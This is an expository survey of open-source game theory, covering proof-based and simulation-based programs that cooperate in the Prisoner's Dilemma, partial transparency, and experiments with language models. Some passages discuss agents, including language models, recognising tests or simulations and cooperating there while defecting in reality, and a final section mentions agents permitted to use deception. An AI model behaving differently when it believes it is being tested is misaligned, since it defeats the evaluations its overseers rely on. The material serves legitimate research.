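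A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so if its proof system is sound, it never cooperates while its opponent defects. This holds for any opponent and any value of k.

This also makes two DupocBots a program equilibrium when k is large. Each player gets 3, and a player could get 5 only by defecting while DupocBot cooperates, but the soundness of the proof system rules that out.

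Unlike the exact-copy program, DupocBot can cooperate with programs whose text differs greatly from its own. Critch and colleagues describe one, CIMCIC, that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot and with copies of itself when k is large, even though two copies might seem likely to get stuck, each ready to cooperate if the other does. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify that its opponent will. It defects against a program whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated, which gives programmers a reason to write readable code.

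The argument also works for programs that act partly at random. Critch and colleagues consider a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. When k is large, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%.

One drawback of DupocBot is that it cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it could safely defect and get 5. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such opponents. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, which would cooperate even with DefectBot. Exploiting CooperateBots might even help cooperation in a population of programs, because DefectBots survive by exploiting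 them.

### The more generous program does worse

Critch and colleagues also reversed DupocBot's default. CupodBot(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will defect. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because proving that DefectBot will defect takes more than ten symbols. CupodBot(1,000,000,000) finds the proof and defects.

Two CupodBots with a large k defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more cooperative than DupocBot. In CupodBot's code a proof of defection causes defection, so Löb's theorem makes defection the self-fulfilling outcome. If the proof system is sound, CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only against opponents that also defect.

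Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations that cooperate only because they know too little to predict a betrayal might betray each other once each can see how the other works. The researchers suggest that an institution should adopt rules more like DupocBot's before it reveals how it works.

Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, though they guessed that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The apparent symmetry between the two programs suggests that they take opposite actions but does not prove it, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof system. For instance, if the system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a short proof about one action might have no equally short counterpart about the other.

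*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the problem by building a proof system in which the symmetry holds exactly. The system is Peano Arithmetic with one added symbol for each action. A further axiom makes one of these symbols equal to 0 and the other equal to 1, but leaves open which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

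Exchanging the two action symbols throughout any proof in this system gives a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with the same number of symbols. This works because the rules of logic do not depend on which symbol appears, the axioms of arithmetic mention neither, and exchanging the symbols in the extra axiom gives another axiom of the system. A statement therefore has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if the exchanged statement does.

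The two actions must also be exchanged in the programs. Doing this everywhere in DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, produces CupodBot. Statements in the system refer to programs by number, and exchanging the action symbols leaves an ordinary number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program a name that contains the action symbols, so that exchanging them turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. It follows that a program's search for a proof succeeds exactly when its mirror image's search does. Replacing both programs in any match with their mirror images reverses both actions.

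Suppose that DupocBot plays a against CupodBot, which plays b. Replacing both programs with their mirror images turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so the match is the same with the seats exchanged. CupodBot is now in the first seat and still plays b. Because it has replaced DupocBot there, it must also play the reverse of a. Hence b is the reverse of a, and exactly one of the two programs cooperates. Soundness rules out the case where that program is DupocBot, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k.

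Neither program finds a proof in this match, so each falls back on its default. It is true that CupodBot will cooperate, but DupocBot cannot prove it within k symbols. The payoffs to the program in each row, when k is large, are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DupocBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| CupodBot | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

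CupodBot never does better than DupocBot against any of these opponents, and against two of them it does worse.

### An error in an easy example

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper by Critch and colleagues, which described a program called DIMCID that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues stated in Example 5.3(a) that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other, but DIMCID defects against CooperateBot, and against every other program, once k is large.

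DIMCID defects whatever its opponent does, because in logic "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So if DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is automatically true. DIMCID searches for a proof of that statement and defects if it finds one. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore leads to a proof that makes it defect, and by Löb's theorem it follows that DIMCID does defect. This result also answers another question that Critch and colleagues had left open, since DupocBot must defect against a program that always defects.

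Checking by hand is risky, because experts can misjudge even a match against a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. Because Lean checks the proofs, readers don't have to trust the models, but they do have to trust Lean itself, a library of mathematical logic, and ten definitions that specify what the programs and proofs are.

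More than half of the code is devoted to proving that the system can verify its own proofs within a limited length, which Critch and colleagues had assumed. They assumed that the length of the verification grows in proportion to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it grows no faster than the 16th power of that length, and showed that this weaker limit is still enough for two DupocBots to cooperate.

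### Where the proofs stop

The outcomes of some matches depend on an unsolved problem in logic. One example involves a program that cooperates unless it can prove, within k symbols, that its opponent's source code is exactly CupodBot's. Against DupocBot it finds no such proof and cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove within k symbols that the other program's search for a proof, also limited to k symbols, will fail.

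A true statement about what a program will do may have no short proof. For example, a program playing against its own copy could search for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, so the proved statement would be false. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so the program finds no proof and defects, although no proof that it defects fits within k symbols.

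The length of proof needed to show that a search fails is tied to how many symbols a system needs to prove that none of its proofs up to a given length contains a contradiction. Nobody knows how many it needs. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings of twelve programs, and the other nine depend on this question. For those nine, they assumed that the necessary short proofs do not exist, then repeated their analysis of the equilibria under the opposite assumption. Under the first assumption, DupocBot defects against the program just described and gets 5 while its opponent gets 0, whereas under the second, both cooperate.

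Other results depend on the choice of proof system. The argument about DupocBot and CupodBot requires a system that treats the two actions identically, so it does not settle what they would do in every version of Peano Arithmetic. The cooperation of two DupocBots requires only that the system can describe programs and check its own proofs with little enough computation. Critch and colleagues think that agents that do not use formal logic might behave similarly if they can represent their own chains of reasoning and how much computation those take, but they did not show that any learned system does so. DupocBot's safety also depends on an error-free proof checker and on reading the code that its opponent actually runs.

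Even with perfect proofs, the players may end up in a bad equilibrium. Two players who each submit DefectBot are still in equilibrium, and Tennenholtz's theorem allows many others. Duclaux and colleagues studied which outcome a population might reach if programs that earn more than average become more common. With eight programs that could read each other fully, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs, one of which defects only against DupocBot, the share fell to 97.5%. These results are encouraging for software that meets many opponents and that people can gradually replace, but less so for a single encounter between two powerful systems, which may have no earlier rounds to learn from.

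The most practical obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find a proof. Critch and colleagues' version of DupocBot tries every possible string in alphabetical order, using an alphabet of 100 characters. There are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of just 50 characters, so no computer could check them all. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs would do by proving theorems about them, because running the searches was impractical.

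However, the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs started with the right proof, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But the right proof depends on the details of both programs, so designers who want a fast search may have to agree on some of those details, which brings back part of the problem with exact copies. Critch and colleagues guessed that a smarter search would let two DupocBots cooperate on an ordinary computer, and left it to others to try. Oesterheld has argued that programs can cooperate with less computation by simulating each other.

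## Programs that cooperate by simulating each other

A program that has its opponent's code can run it. The obvious program for the Prisoner's Dilemma gives its own code to the opponent's program as input, runs that program, and copies the action it outputs. This works if only one player submits it. If both do, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever outputs an action.

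In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) describes a program, εGroundedFairBot, that avoids an endless loop of simulations. With a small probability ε, it cooperates whatever the opponent's program is. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against εGroundedFairBot and copies the opponent's action. It is called "grounded" because the chance of cooperating without simulating lets the chain of simulations end.

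When two of these programs play each other, each new call has a chance ε of ending the chain. The chain reaches n nested simulations with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The expected number of nested simulations is the sum of these probabilities, (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01. The last call cooperates, the call before it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate and get 3 each.

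Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the players meet only once, and the earlier rounds happen inside the simulations. He also showed how to convert other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs of this kind, as long as they respond only to the opponent's last move.

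### How small ε must be

Against DefectBot, the ε-grounded program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies DefectBot's defection, so DefectBot earns 5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average. When ε is below 1/2, this is less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

An opponent that defects only some of the time can do better than DefectBot. Suppose it defects with probability d. It receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so d is the same in both, and the two runs are independent if each draws its own random numbers. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability x = 1 − (1 − ε)d. Against it, cooperating earns 3x on average and defecting earns 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. The opponent's expected payoff is

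(1 − d)3x + d(1 + 4x) = 3 + d[2 − 3(1 − ε)] − (1 − ε)d².

The last term can only lower the payoff. If the bracket is zero or negative, which happens when ε is at most 1/3, defecting never earns an opponent more than 3. If ε is larger, an opponent can earn more than 3 by defecting occasionally. When ε is 0.4, for example, DefectBot earns only 2.6, but an opponent that defects one time in six earns about 3.02. Defecting gains 2 against cooperation but only 1 against defection, and the occasional defector mostly meets cooperation while DefectBot mostly meets defection.

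With these payoffs, two ε-grounded programs are therefore in equilibrium when 0 < ε ≤ 1/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 because its Prisoner's Dilemma pays 4 instead of 5 for exploiting a cooperator. Defecting then gains exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so the same calculation gives 3 + d[1 − 3(1 − ε)], which is at most 3 when ε ≤ 2/3. For the chain to end, only one of the two programs needs a chance of stopping.

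At ε = 1/3 the average chain has only two nested simulations, so cooperation can take much less computation than a search for proofs. However, a higher ε lets DefectBot exploit the program more. DefectBot earns about 2.33 and the program 0.67 at ε = 1/3, compared with 1.04 and 0.99 at ε = 0.01. DefectBot cannot exploit DupocBot.

A low ε is also risky because it makes long chains of simulations more likely. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an opponent that simulates for a limited time and defects if it has no answer by then. About 12% of chains reach 20 nested simulations when ε is 0.1, compared with about 0.03% when ε is 1/3. Filan suggested to Oesterheld that the repeated simulation was wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but thought a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of it.

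### Cooperating with different code

The ε-grounded program responds to what its opponent does, so the spacing and order of tests in the opponent's code don't matter. It can also handle a program that nobody can prove anything about, such as a large neural network, as long as it can run that program.

A program that judges its opponent by the text of its code is also easy to exploit. In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. He thought the winner had contained such words and defected anyway.

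Programs can cooperate even if their programmers chose different methods. Oesterheld proved that the ε-grounded program cooperates with DupocBot and with CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. If CIMCIC cooperates, the ε-grounded program will either cooperate outright or copy that cooperation. CIMCIC can prove this, so it cooperates.

PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that it can prove would defect against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxed PrudentBot's test to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with at least a set probability, no greater than 1 − ε. The exact-copy program remains incompatible with all of these programs.

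### Opponents that always cooperate

Like DupocBot and tit for tat, the ε-grounded program cooperates with CooperateBot and so misses the extra payoff of 2 it could get by defecting. Filan found this sad, arguing that most things in an agent's surroundings are not strategic and that some people who enter programming tournaments submit naive programs.

Oesterheld was less sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is a flaw, because an apparent CooperateBot may be part of a more complicated strategy. Its author might choose at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with opponents that would cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that runs the same check using the second, and so on. A program that defects against CooperateBot gains 2, but it loses 3 if it meets the second program and cooperates. How much this matters depends on who wrote the opponent. Oesterheld would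 expect such schemes from someone who has published on program equilibrium, but he guessed that perhaps 30% of tournament entries don't work, and those are worth exploiting.

It is also hard to write a program that exploits only the right opponents, because it would have to find out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. A program acts only once in a program game, so it can't defect and watch what happens, as a player in a repeated game can. A programmer can add a rule to defect against any program that never reads its opponent's code, which catches the simplest cases. Oesterheld regards such rules as useful tricks for winning tournaments but not as a satisfying solution.

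### Three or more players

With three players, the number of simulations can grow without limit if each program simulates both of the others. Suppose each call stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise starts two more. The first call starts 1.8 simulations on average, those start 3.24 in total, and the process has only about an 11% chance of finishing.

A program can sometimes sustain cooperation by simulating one opponent chosen at random, but this fails in a three-player game from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). Players 2 and 3 can each add 3 to everyone's payoff or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only do nothing or move 3 from one of them to the other, so it has to know whom to punish. If it simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

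Cooper and colleagues solved both problems by treating a program's random numbers as part of its input, so that whoever simulates the program can choose them. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and finds the first one below ε. If that number is at the top of the list, the program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, on shortened versions of the list.

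Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The program runs everyone on the list that starts with 0.04, where they all act immediately, and on the list that starts with 0.35, where they can look back one step. This gives it the history of a two-round game, including who defected first, and it then chooses its move for the third round. Every simulation has a shorter list than the program that started it, so the process always ends. For a small ε, the programs would repeat the same simulations so often that their average running time would be infinite, but storing and reusing each result makes the average finite.

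### Shared and private random numbers

The payoffs these programs can sustain depend on whether all the players receive the same list. Cooper and colleagues proved that if they do, the programs can sustain any set of payoffs that the players could reach together, provided that each gets strictly more than its threat point. This folk theorem is almost as broad as Tennenholtz's for exact copies, and in one respect it goes further, because the shared list lets the players coordinate their random choices. In Chicken, for example, the programs can use a shared number as the coin toss that decides who swerves.

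Filan found private random numbers more realistic. Each program must then simulate the others using its own list, so it sees a sample of how they might behave rather than what they will do. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the drawback with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If at least two do so, the lawyer enforces a split of 9 each, but if only one does, the lawyer cannot stop a defector.

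Each pirate can guarantee itself at most 9 if the others try to punish it, so Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which all three cooperate and get 10. Programs like those of Cooper and colleagues cannot sustain this equilibrium with private numbers. Pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a number so far down the list that it is the same in every simulation a given opponent runs. Each of the other two then has at most a 3/4 chance of observing a defection, and their observations are independent of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does.

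If the other two pirates respond to a defection by hiring a lawyer, they both do so only 9/16 of the time. When pirate 1 defects, it gets 9 in those cases and 14 in the rest, for an average of about 11.19. When it cooperates, it gets 9 or 10, for an average of about 9.44. Since it defects three quarters of the time, its overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, it still averages about 10.66.

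Cooper and colleagues then proved that programs can't do better in the pirates' game if they use their opponents' code only by running it and don't punish by running forever. How deep a program's simulations go depends on its random numbers. A pirate can defect only when its own simulations go deep, and the others detect this only when theirs go even deeper. To deter pirate 1, pirate 2 must usually go deeper than pirate 1. But pirate 2 could then defect at those greater depths, so pirate 1 must usually go deeper again, and this cannot continue indefinitely.

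With private numbers, simulation therefore can't sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, although it still works in many games. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. The game in which player 1 must choose whom to punish is one of these, and full cooperation is an equilibrium in it when ε is below 1/6. Exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain in other games is still unknown.

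Players can sometimes sustain more outcomes by using different programs than by all using the same one. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. Their general-purpose program for private numbers cannot sustain sending and returning, but a simple pair of programs can. Player 2's program always returns the $4. Player 1's program simulates player 2's program twice and sends the money only if both simulations return the $4.

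One simulation would not be enough. If player 2 were greedy with probability g, it would receive the money with probability 1 − g and then keep $(2 + 4g) on average, so its expected payoff would be (1 − g)(2 + 4g) dollars. At g = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 it gets by always being fair. With two simulations, it receives the money with probability (1 − g)², and its expected payoff is 2 − 6g² + 4g³ dollars, which is never more than $2.

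### When simulation costs something

The programs discussed so far could simulate each other without losing any payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up an amount c of its payoff to learn what the other is about to do, and then make its best response. Only one player simulates, so there is no infinite loop.

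The cost of simulation matters in the $3 game because if player 1 always simulated, player 2 would always be fair, and player 1 could then save money by not simulating. Player 2 could then be greedy again. Both players can instead settle on randomizing. Simulating saves player 1 $3 whenever player 2 is about to be greedy, so it breaks even when player 2 is greedy with probability c/3, which is 10% if c is 30 cents. Player 2 has no reason to change if player 1 sends the money unchecked one time in three and simulates otherwise, because greed then earns an average of $6/3 = $2, the same as fairness.

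Player 1 averages $3.60 and player 2 gets $2, whereas player 1 gets $3 and player 2 gets nothing if player 1 keeps the money. Both gain, but player 2 is still sometimes greedy because simulation isn't free. If a simulation costs more than 75 cents, player 1 does better to keep the money, and this equilibrium disappears. Keeping the money remains an equilibrium at any positive cost if player 1 expects player 2 to be greedy. The model assumes that the simulating player always does what is best for itself once it has the result, so it leaves out threats that would hurt the player who carried them out.

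### Running the agent that will really act

All of these results require one side to be able to run the exact agent it will face, and to choose that agent's inputs. The method that uses lists of random numbers also requires that side to control the agent's randomness. This is easy if the agent is a self-contained program, but harder if it draws random numbers from its own hardware, or if its behaviour depends on the time of day or on messages that arrive while it runs.

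The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real interaction. The ε-grounded program ensures this within the model by giving its opponent the same input in both cases. Quicker tests can lose this protection. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to avoid nested simulations by checking how an opponent treats CooperateBot. An opponent can pass this test by cooperating with programs that, like CooperateBot, never look at their opponent's code, and then defect in the real game.

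Outside the model, an agent may find other clues that it is being simulated, as language models do when they recognise tests. An opponent that always recognised a simulation could cooperate there and defect in reality, which would earn it 5 every time and leave the ε-grounded program with nothing. Much less reliable recognition would also break the equilibrium. If an opponent recognises a simulation with probability s, and cooperates whenever it does, the (1 − ε) in the earlier formula becomes (1 − ε)(1 − s). With ε at 0.1, occasional defection becomes profitable once the opponent recognises about 26% of its simulations.

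## What happens when agents can see only part of each other

Proof and simulation both require the opponent's exact program. Most of today's advanced AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set by training. A program that has a network's weights can still simulate it, but the weights do not state a rule such as "cooperate if the other side will", so it is hard to prove what the network will do. A network that reads another network is also hard to build. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that if two networks take each other as input, at least one must accept an input with as many numbers as it has weights. Successful networks usually have far more weights than numbers in their input.

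Agents rarely have full access to each other. One agent may be able to question another, or it may know only that the same company made both. How much they can cooperate then depends on transparency, meaning how much an agent can learn about another's decision procedure before it acts.

### Beliefs in place of code

Duclaux and colleagues extended the program game to agents that can see only part of each other. Each player still submits a program, but that program now receives a belief instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. A rule called the transparency map, τ, determines the belief that each program produces in its opponent. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, player 1's action is run(p, τ(q)) and player 2's is run(q, τ(p)).

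If τ(q) gives probability 1 to q for every q, the game is the same as the one with readable code. If τ(q) is the same for every q, neither program gets any information about the other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

A game with only two programs, Traitor and Loyal, illustrates partial visibility. Traitor always defects. Loyal cooperates if it assigns at least 60% probability to its opponent being Loyal, and otherwise defects. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma.

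Suppose first that Loyal's belief is 70% when it faces another Loyal and 40% when it faces Traitor. Two Loyals then cooperate and get 3 each. A player who switches to Traitor lowers the opponent's belief to 40%, so the opponent defects and the player gets 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though neither program is certain what it is facing.

Now suppose the belief is 70% whichever program the opponent submits. If a player switches from Loyal to Traitor, the opponent still cooperates and the player gets 5. The only equilibrium left is for both to submit Traitor.

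Whether Loyal cooperates also depends on its cutoff. In the first case, a cutoff of 80% would stop two Loyals from cooperating, and a cutoff of 30% would make Loyal cooperate with Traitor.

### Changes that the other side cannot detect

Duclaux and colleagues turned the second case into a theorem. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent and takes whatever action the player wants. This must be possible for every program the player might submit and every belief that program might receive. If both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game. (The theorem covers equilibria in which nobody randomises.)

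Suppose that in some equilibrium of the program game, player 1 could do better in the base game by changing its action while player 2's stayed the same. By assumption, player 1 has another program that takes the better action and looks the same to player 2. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it acts as before, and player 1 gains by switching. This contradicts the assumption that the programs were in equilibrium. Each player's action must therefore be a best response to the other's, which makes the pair an equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, the players can reach any such equilibrium by submitting programs that ignore their input.

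In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. In the pie game with a demand of 80, it leaves only the two outcomes in which one player locks in and the other waits, so the players can no longer sustain the even split that was possible with readable programs.

Testing a system from outside can easily run into this problem. If player 2 knows only how player 1's program behaves on a set of test inputs, player 1 can change the program's behaviour on every other input without player 2 finding out. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter opportunism only if a program cannot tell test inputs from those in the real interaction. The simulating programs fail for the same reason against an opponent that recognises when it is being simulated.

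The theorem establishes when transparency is useless, but it does not imply that any extra transparency helps. A more informative signal lets programs detect more deviations, but it also changes the input they act on, which could disrupt an arrangement that worked before. Duclaux and colleagues left open whether equilibrium cooperation rises steadily with transparency in general.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

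Duclaux and colleagues calculated the answer for a fixed set of eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. The set contained CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that simulate how the opponent treats others. The payoffs were 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. Each program went through the opponents its belief allowed, worked out which of them it would cooperate with, and added up their probabilities. It cooperated if the total reached a cutoff, which the paper calls the program's caution.

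The beliefs gave the most weight to programs that resembled the real opponent. One version measured resemblance in behaviour, by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and the other compared the structure of their code. Duclaux and colleagues could vary transparency from 0 to 1 by changing how sharply the weight fell as resemblance decreased. They defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so a transparency of 0.5 means the signal supplies 1.5 bits on average.

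The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and full cooperation abruptly became possible at 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and their programs cooperated with each other about a fifth of the time.

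These sharp thresholds depend on the table's assumption that certain short proofs do not exist. Whether they exist is the unsolved problem about the length of proofs, and the results of some matches between the eight programs depend on it. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. For more cautious programs, cooperative equilibria also appeared at some low levels of transparency and disappeared at higher ones.

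The fixed set of programs is a more serious limitation. Someone facing real opponents would want to write a program that resembles DupocBot and then defects, but players could not add a ninth program to the set. DupocBot also loses its guarantee against exploitation under partial transparency. Its proofs are still correct, but they are about the programs it treats as possible opponents, and the real opponent may not be one of them.

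### A single number for similarity

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues modeled agents that see much less of each other. Each agent learns only one number, a possibly noisy measure of how different the two agents' policies are. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might see that they came from the same code base.

In the main example, a player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4, instead of the usual 5, for exploiting a cooperator. Each player chooses a threshold for its agent. Each agent then observes the gap between the two thresholds plus its own random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is no greater than its threshold.

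If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the error never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.75 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.25, so player 1's agent cooperates only if its error is at most 0.5, which happens half the time. Player 2's agent cooperates if its error is at most 0.75, which happens three quarters of the time. Player 1 now averages 2.75, down from 3, because lowering its threshold also made its agent look less similar to player 2's.

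The result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 5, the same change would raise player 1's average to 3.125, and two thresholds of 1 would no longer be an equilibrium. Even with the original payoffs, the number makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1 form an equilibrium, but so do any two thresholds of zero or less, which make both agents always defect.

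Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also proved a folk theorem, which says that any outcome giving each player at least its threat point is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. One number can thus support as much cooperation as readable code, but the measure may have to be strange. To sustain a lopsided outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, their construction treats two different policies as alike and two copies of the same policy as different.

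More natural measures lead to fairer outcomes. Suppose the measure is lowest for copies, treats the two players alike, and gives little information when it is high. Then, in symmetric games where each player's action adds a separate amount to each payoff, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. If one player were getting less, it could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. This would rule out the very unequal deals that readable programs can sustain. But this result does not cover the pie game, because the value of locking in there depends on whether the other player also locks in.

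Unlike most of the theory, this model has also been the basis for training small neural networks. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues built a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are complicated functions that a network has to learn. Each network scores −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. When two randomly initialised networks took turns learning to do well against each other, all 26 runs ended at or close to mutual defection. A network gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, and neither did so at the start.

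The researchers then added a pretraining stage, in which each network learned to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. With pretraining, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of pretraining, but quickly lost some of that cooperation when they began training against each other. Learned agents can therefore reach these equilibria, though here they needed pretraining, and the designers also supplied an honest measure of similarity.

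### Language models that receive a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respond to such a number without special training. They described a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma to nine models, gave a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and asked each model ten times at every score. When the description didn't mention similarity, eight of the models defected essentially every time. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

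Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cooperated more as the score rose. They never cooperated at a score of 0% and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.

The models' written reasoning helps to explain the differences. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, as causal decision theory recommends. Others read the score as the probability b that both players would make the same choice, which is close to evidential reasoning. Most often, these models assumed that the other player would defect whenever the choices did not match. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is then worth 3b and defecting 1, so cooperating is better if b is above 1/3. A few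 assumed instead that the other player would do the opposite of whatever they did. Defecting is then worth b + 5(1 − b), and cooperating is better only if b is above 5/7. Even a careful evidential reasoner therefore needs more than the score to decide what to do.

More troublingly, it made little difference where the models were told the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it measured agreement on a particular test, such as moral dilemmas, personality questions or hard exam questions. When the score supposedly came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when it reached 100%.

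When Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores, the choice of test did matter, because it changed the scores. The models rarely agreed on the hard exam questions, so their scores were low and they defected almost every time. With scores from the moral and personality tests, they mostly cooperated. But when the models judged similarity themselves, by reading one another's answers and reasoning, they rated each other as much more alike on the exam than their answers were.

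In the theory, similarity sustains cooperation because a player who switches to a more selfish policy changes the similarity score. A model that cooperates because of a meaningless score lacks this protection, so anyone who can make up a high score can exploit it. The experiment shows that many current models are inclined to cooperate with agents they believe to be similar, but not that this cooperation would be an equilibrium.

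### Language models that write programs

An AI system whose weights nobody can interpret could still play a program game by writing a program to act for it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperated.

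OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so that a label such as "TitForTat" could not reveal the answer. The model's accuracy fell only to 84.2%. Models did worse on strategies that act partly at random.

This skill is useful in a program game but not sufficient. Tit for tat and a program that always cooperates both count as cooperative on this test, although only tit for tat punishes defection. A player deciding whether to defect needs to know which one it is facing.

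Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten rounds in each run. In every round, each agent wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten moves of a game. While running, a program could read its opponent's current code, and the agents could study the code from earlier rounds before writing the next version. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third group could use deception.

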